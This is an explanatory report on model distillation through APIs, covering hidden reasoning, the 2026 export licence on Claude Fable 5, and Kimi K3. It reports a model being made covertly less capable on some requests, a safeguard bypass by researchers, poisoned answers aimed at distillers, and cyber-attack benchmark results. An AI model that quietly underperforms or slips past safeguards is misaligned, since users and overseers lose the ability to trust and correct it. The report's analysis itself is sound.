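Customers read a model's reasoning to find out why the model went wrong. O’Shei argues that the reasoning, although not always reliable, often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following its instructions. Customers who see only a summary may miss the chance to stop the agent before it does damage, such as deleting a database. The provider can still read the full reasoning, but it does not know what each customer told its agents to do and has less reason than the customer to watch them. Customers also pay for the reasoning tokens they cannot see.

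Preserved thinking also creates problems for developers, who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or changing the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers other ways to do both, and warns that developers who drop the thinking blocks instead may use significantly more output tokens. Still, a developer whose request fails the check gets an error message and can fix the program.

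A provider that alters an answer doesn't tell the customer, because distillers would see the notice too. Anthropic has used at least one covert measure of this kind. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed the API silently adding fabricated tool definitions to some sessions. A student model trained on recordings of those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

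Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, drew criticism for a hidden limit on its answers. When Anthropic's separate classifiers flagged a request for distillation, Anthropic had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it and told the customer, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But for requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic made Fable less effective without telling the customer. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the passage in the model's 319-page documentation that disclosed this. Lambert called a model that quietly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned", as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports.

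Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 openly. In the apology, which Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users. It called its choice of an invisible one "the wrong tradeoff". The argument about narrowness has some merit. When Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the visible biology filter passed the question to the weaker model. But the reporter could see the mistake and publicise it, and by the next day Fable was answering normally.

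Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and about 5,000 innocent customers. If all the accounts were equally active, 84% of the altered answers would go to innocent customers. A wrongly flagged software company would receive slightly worse code and look for the fault in its own prompts, and it could not appeal because it would not know it had been flagged.

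## The export licence imposed on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Providers adopted identity checks, account caps and hidden reasoning voluntarily. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days and is the only case in which the US government has applied export controls to API access itself. Officials feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models for hacking, and did not cite distillation as a reason.

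### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which went on general sale, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

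At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad or release either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. He reportedly acted because researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. One user, Charlie Bullock, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the model was working at five o'clock and offline at eight.

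On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it worldwide, a day after Lutnick withdrew the whole order.

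In the meantime Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers disagreed with its secretary, who had considered the safeguards inadequate.

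According to Lutnick's withdrawal letter, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. In a post on X, quoted by Bove (2026), Lutnick said that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He reserved the right to impose the licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

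None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to find out its users' nationality. The order had depended entirely on that information, and Lutnick withdrew the order even though Anthropic had not obtained it.

### Misuse, not distillation

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Cutting off access is a sensible response to that worry, although a hacker keeps any software flaws the model has already found. It would have been an odd response to copying, because the order left Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's other models on sale, and by Anthropic's account the large campaign it attributed to Alibaba had ended on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 was released.

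The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's position as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it: a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

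Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find them too. Its first statement mentioned only that Fable had found flaws. On 30 June it added that Fable had in one case also shown how to exploit one, and that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The government's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders have had to weigh Anthropic's tests against Sacks's description.

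Tech Policy Press describes a further disagreement, over principle. Some hold that controlling a model achieves little if comparable models can do the same thing, while others hold that a dangerous capability is worth controlling whatever else exists. BIS accepted the first view in January 2025, when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one from the AI Diffusion Rule. If Anthropic's tests were right, a licence for Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from a Chinese intelligence service, which could get it from a Chinese company.

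Some people doubted that the flaw was the real reason for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a theory that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. Others blamed an older dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense that the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta", even if the security concern was legitimate.

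Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was publicly delighted by the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Both facts lend the theory some support. But on 26 June, after a government request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers. Anthropic was therefore not the only company to face restrictions, although, unlike OpenAI, it was under an order backed by criminal penalties.

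### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly to American companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they usually concern specific customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

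The first authority Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a provision about particular countries in an order that also covered Canadians and Germans, and notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk had some factual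 basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

A letter limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend in court, but not much easier to obey, because Anthropic would still have had to identify those countries' citizens among its users.

Commerce also has to show that the models are something export law covers. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify any such item, and Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

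### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if a model counts as technology, a licence is necessary only when somebody exports it. Exports include sending it abroad and "deemed exports", which occur when somebody releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat such a release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to France.

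API customers don't receive source code or weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest example of controlled technology, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

Commerce could argue instead that some of the answers are technology. An answer containing information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool might meet the definition, and the customer clearly receives it. But the Harvard essay points out that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. It would also be hard to justify a ban on all use this way, because very few of Fable's answers could qualify.

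The remaining question is whether access itself is an export. In its 2009 letter on rented computing capacity and similar opinions in 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. An agency may change its position, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons.

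Commerce might argue that if a customer can train a copy of a model by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation, access may amount to release. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument by comparing distillation with the recovery of source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can recover something like the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. On that reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release.

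The comparison is fair on the wording of the rule. In one respect distillation is even further from release, because the copier trains different weights and never recovers the teacher's. Commerce would have a better argument from the law's purpose than from its text, because export controls exist to keep capabilities from certain buyers, and a copier may still end up with much of the capability.

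Officials had other options, each with difficulties. The Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services, but the emergency powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The export regulations also exclude widely disseminated software, and according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exclusion. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category in its control list to publish technical thresholds for all developers. Companies would then at least know in advance which models might be restricted.

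### The Remote Access Security Act and the Legion lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would remove much of the doubt by letting BIS control remote access under the 2018 Act, alongside exports. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection such as the internet, to an item subject to US jurisdiction. BIS would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. It would still have to show that the model was an item subject to its jurisdiction, and decide which models and which foreigners to cover.

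The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The referral was still the last recorded action in June.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that Congress believes BIS lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The announcement from McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

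A lawsuit filed on 23 June might have settled the question sooner. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had been using Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, and also raised the point about informational materials.

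Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before the court had decided whether it was lawful, and there is no public report of a ruling since. Courts generally dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in force, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. Lutnick reserved the right to do so, which would give Legion some basis for continuing. Without a judgment, the legal status of remote access remains unclear, because the June order conflicts with BIS's published opinions.

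### Losses to customers and allies

The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off. Few customers can have built much on it by then, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. But some software moves automatically to a provider's newest model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), so a company could have come to depend on Fable without deciding to. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task.

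These customers had little redress. According to Spencer Fane, ordinary service contracts typically give credits for short outages and may allow a customer to leave after a very long one, but make no provision for an 18-day suspension ordered by the government. Customers also had no part in the talks between Anthropic and Commerce.

The licence affected allied governments' trust more than their work. Fortune (2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Project Glasswing to look for weaknesses in their systems. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to organisations in the United States. When Fable returned to the public on 1 July, Anthropic was still discussing wider Mythos access with the government, including for its international partners. Ordinary Claude subscribers therefore had Fable back while allied agencies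 were still waiting for Mythos 5 to help secure their networks.

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States long kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades.

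### Support and criticism

The best evidence for the order's supporters is how quickly it took effect. Anthropic shut off both models within about three hours of receiving the letter, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare. A provider can cut off every customer at once from a model on its own servers, but chip controls cannot recall chips that buyers already have. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's account of both sides, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this reading, a frontier model with civilian and military uses is exactly the kind of technology they are meant to control.

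Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power earlier that month, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and the law protected companies from political favouritism. The company objected to how Lutnick had acted. It argued that one narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

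The order was hard to assess because Commerce did not publish the letter, and until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, most people knew its terms only from Anthropic's description. The order also contradicted the administration's stated policy. An executive order issued on 2 June, ten days earlier, had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety.

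Other critics worried about competition with China. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, notes that the same administration had been urging other countries to adopt American AI. Froman writes that foreign customers must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and somewhat weaker open models, most of them Chinese. In July, the Peterson Institute for International Economics published a commentary titled *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*.

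These are forecasts of what customers will do, and an 18-day interruption may not be enough to make many of them switch. The Chinese alternative improved soon afterwards, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that depending on China carries a similar risk, because Beijing could restrict its companies' future models. But a customer who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that version whatever either government decides.

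### What a nationality rule requires

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but a provider that must not serve any foreign national can serve only the people whose status it has checked. To take an invented figure, if Anthropic had held proof of status for one American user in twenty, the other 95% would have lost access.

Passports alone would not have supplied that proof. The regulations do not count a permanent resident of the United States as a foreign person, so a Chinese passport does not show whether its holder was covered. Companies count as foreign if they were incorporated abroad. A Delaware company acting for a Chinese laboratory would have qualified as American, at least until it let a foreign national use the model. A Canadian programmer on a temporary visa in Boston would not have qualified. Anthropic's own policy would allow the Canadian and, if Anthropic knew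 who owned it, refuse the Delaware company.

Anthropic also rarely knows who its customers' customers are. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to trace every internal tool, automated workflow and software agent that might pass prompts to a restricted model, and to find out which foreign employees and contractors can use them. Under a nationality rule, thousands of businesses that have never needed to check their users' nationalities would have to start doing so.

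Commerce avoided all this on 26 June by exempting named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody there had to prove their nationality. Such a list was practical for Mythos 5, which had few users, all known to Anthropic, but not for a public product. Fable 5 came back only when Lutnick dropped the licence and relied on a classifier that judges the content of a request, regardless of who sends it. A classifier that blocks hacking requests would not stop a laboratory from collecting Claude's answers to ordinary programming questions. A short list of approved organisations would make that much harder, but it would also exclude nearly every other customer.

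## Kimi K3: how much of a rival model came through an API

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, 15 days after Fable 5 became publicly available again. Six days later, a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build K3. The government has not published its evidence, but tests of K3 and experiments on smaller models give some idea of how much of K3 could have come from Claude.

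K3 came close to the best American models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* ranked it behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models the company tested. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 beat it on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work done by AI agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, citing a preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That score placed K3 about six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI, exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models.

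### The White House accusation

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation on X. He said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3, and called this "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He also said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in February, but that was before Fable 5 existed.

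Kratsios also accused Moonshot of getting around the chip controls. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies.

Both charges may be true, but if either is, the other explains less of K3. A laboratory with plenty of GB300s could train a strong base model and run its own reinforcement learning, so it would need less from Claude. If Moonshot used both the chips and Claude, a perfect API control would have stopped only part of what went into K3.

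Kratsios complained that Moonshot had taken Claude's answers covertly and against Anthropic's terms. The administration did not object to distillation or open weights in themselves, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

### Whether Moonshot had time

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded sarcastically on X, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian counted from 1 July and left out the period of about three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before Anthropic suspended it. Including those days, Moonshot had about 18 days of possible access before the release.

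That is far too short to train a model of this size from scratch. K3's knowledge also reportedly ends in early 2026, months before Fable 5 existed. But developers mostly use distilled answers in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training. They can add new material at that stage shortly before a release.

Anthropic later alleged that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. At that rate, 18 days would yield about 540,000 exchanges. Nathan Lambert estimated that exchanges in the earlier campaigns averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the total at 5 to 14 billion tokens. The operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba worked about 20 times as fast, which would raise the total to 115 to 290 billion. For comparison, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens.

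Moonshot could therefore have collected enough answers, but using them was harder because it also had to clean the data, train on it and test the result before 16 July. Some of the answers may not have been Fable's, since Anthropic routed requests it recognised as distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot had time for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but hardly enough to make Fable the main source of K3's abilities.

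Post-training alone can make a measurable difference to a model's performance. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training K3 further, without adding parameters. The new model scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams. The result does not show how long the post-training took or where the training data came from.

A simpler explanation is that Moonshot used answers from older Claude models, which it had been querying for much longer. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If Moonshot kept those answers, it could have used them in K3 without querying Fable 5. Kratsios could then be wrong about Fable but right that Moonshot copied from Claude.

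### What the sceptics accept

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. In coding sessions, he found K3 about equal to the best public models of early 2026. Ball now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. OpenAI has complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025, so he had no obvious reason to play down its role.

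Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that K3 owed much of its success to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. She compared distillation to teaching students to pass a test, which can raise their scores without giving them the understanding the test is meant to measure. Shen reports that several AI experts objected mainly to the word "theft", calling the accusation political or reckless and saying that a model's output is not under copyright. They may be right about the law, but that does not settle whether Moonshot used Claude's answers.

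Moonshot was also a strong developer before Fable 5 appeared. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, though it lagged behind the leading American models.

Mowshowitz agrees with the sceptics that distillation is far from a full explanation of K3, but thinks some clearly took place. Users found signs of Claude in K3's behaviour. One reported that it called itself Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that its reasoning followed Claude's habits, such as ending with decisions about formatting. Jan Betley, an AI researcher, asked K3 how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Like Claude, K3 gave a lower probability when the question concerned an investment in Anthropic.

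These signs strongly suggest that some text from Claude went into K3. They don't show which Claude model it came from or how many answers Moonshot used, and some Claude text would have reached K3 through ordinary web pages. They are also weak evidence of how much of Claude's ability K3 gained, because a student model can pick up its teacher's name and mannerisms from far less text than it needs to learn the teacher's skills.

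Mowshowitz reports two attempts to estimate how much distillation helped K3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's base model was about eight months behind the American leaders, while Mowshowitz's median guess for the finished model was six months. If both are right, good post-training made up about two months, and distillation accounted for some of that. Gavin Leech, another researcher, estimated that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of the amount by which K3's benchmark scores exceeded expectations. In Leech's estimate, three of those 15 percentage points came from imitating Claude's answers, and the other 12 from having frontier models grade or select K3's own work. Both estimates are educated guesses by people without access to Moonshot's records.

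The trend line can support either side. K3 made no sudden leap that only Fable 5 could explain. But Chinese laboratories may have distilled American models throughout the period the trend covers, in which case the whole line would have been lower without distillation.

### What distillation transfers in experiments

DeepSeek published one of the cleanest comparisons in its January 2025 paper on R1. It took a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained one copy with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with R1.

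| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the first copy and R1 in maths, but only 43% in science, probably because the science questions depend more on knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in its main round of training. The quality of the student model also matters. A much smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% in maths after DeepSeek trained it on the same examples.

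DeepSeek had an advantage over Moonshot because it owned the teacher model and could use all of that model's reasoning, whereas Anthropic's customers normally see only a summary.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Given enough attempts at each problem, the base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. A distilled model, however, solved problems that its base model could not. Distillation can therefore add abilities that a laboratory might not get from its own reinforcement learning, at least with the training methods of early 2025.

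Older experiments found narrower gains. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models improved little on tasks the collected answers did not cover, and their factual accuracy did not catch up with ChatGPT's. The team concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation. The finding is less discouraging for a copier now that the model being copied writes out long reasoning to train on, but the copier still needs a good base model.

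K3's base model is the part that Moonshot is least likely to have obtained through an API. Claude's answers do not reveal how Anthropic arranged the network that produced them. K3 has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time. Moonshot says that K3's architecture, together with better training methods and data, makes the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into capability. The better data could include Claude's answers, so some of that gain may not be Moonshot's own work.

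K3 is also much bigger than its predecessor, K2, which has one trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In *JFinBench*, larger open-weight models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and score across nine models. Larger models need more chips and electricity, which is where the compute controls apply.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

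In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went well beyond Kratsios's claim in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on the distillation of American models. They said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. On K3, they said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5, but gave no amount.

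The agencies inferred the "core" claim from the sophistication and scale of the campaigns, which they put at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges for all six companies. DeepSeek trained its original V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the text used to train that one model. Good post-training data is more valuable than its volume suggests, as DeepSeek's experiment shows. But to show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need evidence of how much worse the models would have been without it, and they published none.

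Their account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. It later released updated versions of both, which might explain the discrepancy.

| Teachers on the agencies' list | Release | First DeepSeek version with time to use them |
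|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 previews | February to spring 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025), or just possibly V3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

If "V3" means every version up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used all these teachers. The stated period still doesn't fit the list, because nobody could query GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 by mid-2025. The model overview in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a medical study, dates Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or some of the models don't belong on the list.

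The dates also undermine the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure is for the original V3, and few of the listed teachers were available then. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also did not write the long reasoning traces for which R1 became known. A better objection is that the figure covered only the computing for the final training run, while many people compared it with American companies' whole budgets.

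There are other signs of hasty editing. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for one Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model, so Moonshot could have downloaded it without deceiving anyone. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, although Google released it a few weeks after M2 came out. A later version of M2 may again explain this.

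The errors make the advisory weak evidence for any claim that depends on timing, including the one about Fable 5 and K3. The campaigns may still have happened. The NSA may well have intelligence it cannot publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI had independently described similar activity.

The agencies recommended three measures to American AI companies:

- **Detection:** look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that go straight to their maximum.
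- **Altered answers:** subtly change the responses to suspected distillers, so that copying pays less.
- **Shared intelligence:** compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to reveal campaigns spread over several of them.

Sharing intelligence addresses a weakness, because each provider sees only its own part of a campaign. Altering answers is more doubtful. The agencies themselves report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect this, and Libon and colleagues showed that fairly simple data cleaning can undo much of the damage. Anthropic had also dropped a hidden limit on Fable 5 three months earlier, after its customers objected.

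### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the K3 accusation in late July. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* and describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response. DW reports that it came days after Washington threatened sanctions.

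The ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. Like Xian, it pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

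CSET notes that the ministry rejected the distillation charge while arguing that everyone distils. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, but arguing that everyone does it gives Chinese companies a defence if the denial turns out to be false.

The ministry did not name the American companies it had in mind. If some have distilled Chinese models, they may have used ones whose developers, like Moonshot, publish the weights for others to build on. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids customers to train rival models on Claude's answers. The comparison therefore doesn't undermine the American objection to covert access, though it would undermine an objection to distillation in general.

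### The remaining gap in hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the kind of ability that had led to the licence order on Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at such tasks in June 2026.

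One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

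| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American figure for ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage. K3 completed the whole break-in on a simulated network once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

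The table compares K3 with American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers don't get the models in that form. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap between K3 and the Fable 5 that an ordinary hacker can use is smaller than the table suggests. K3 also tends to use many tokens, so the limit of 100 million per attempt may have reduced its performance.

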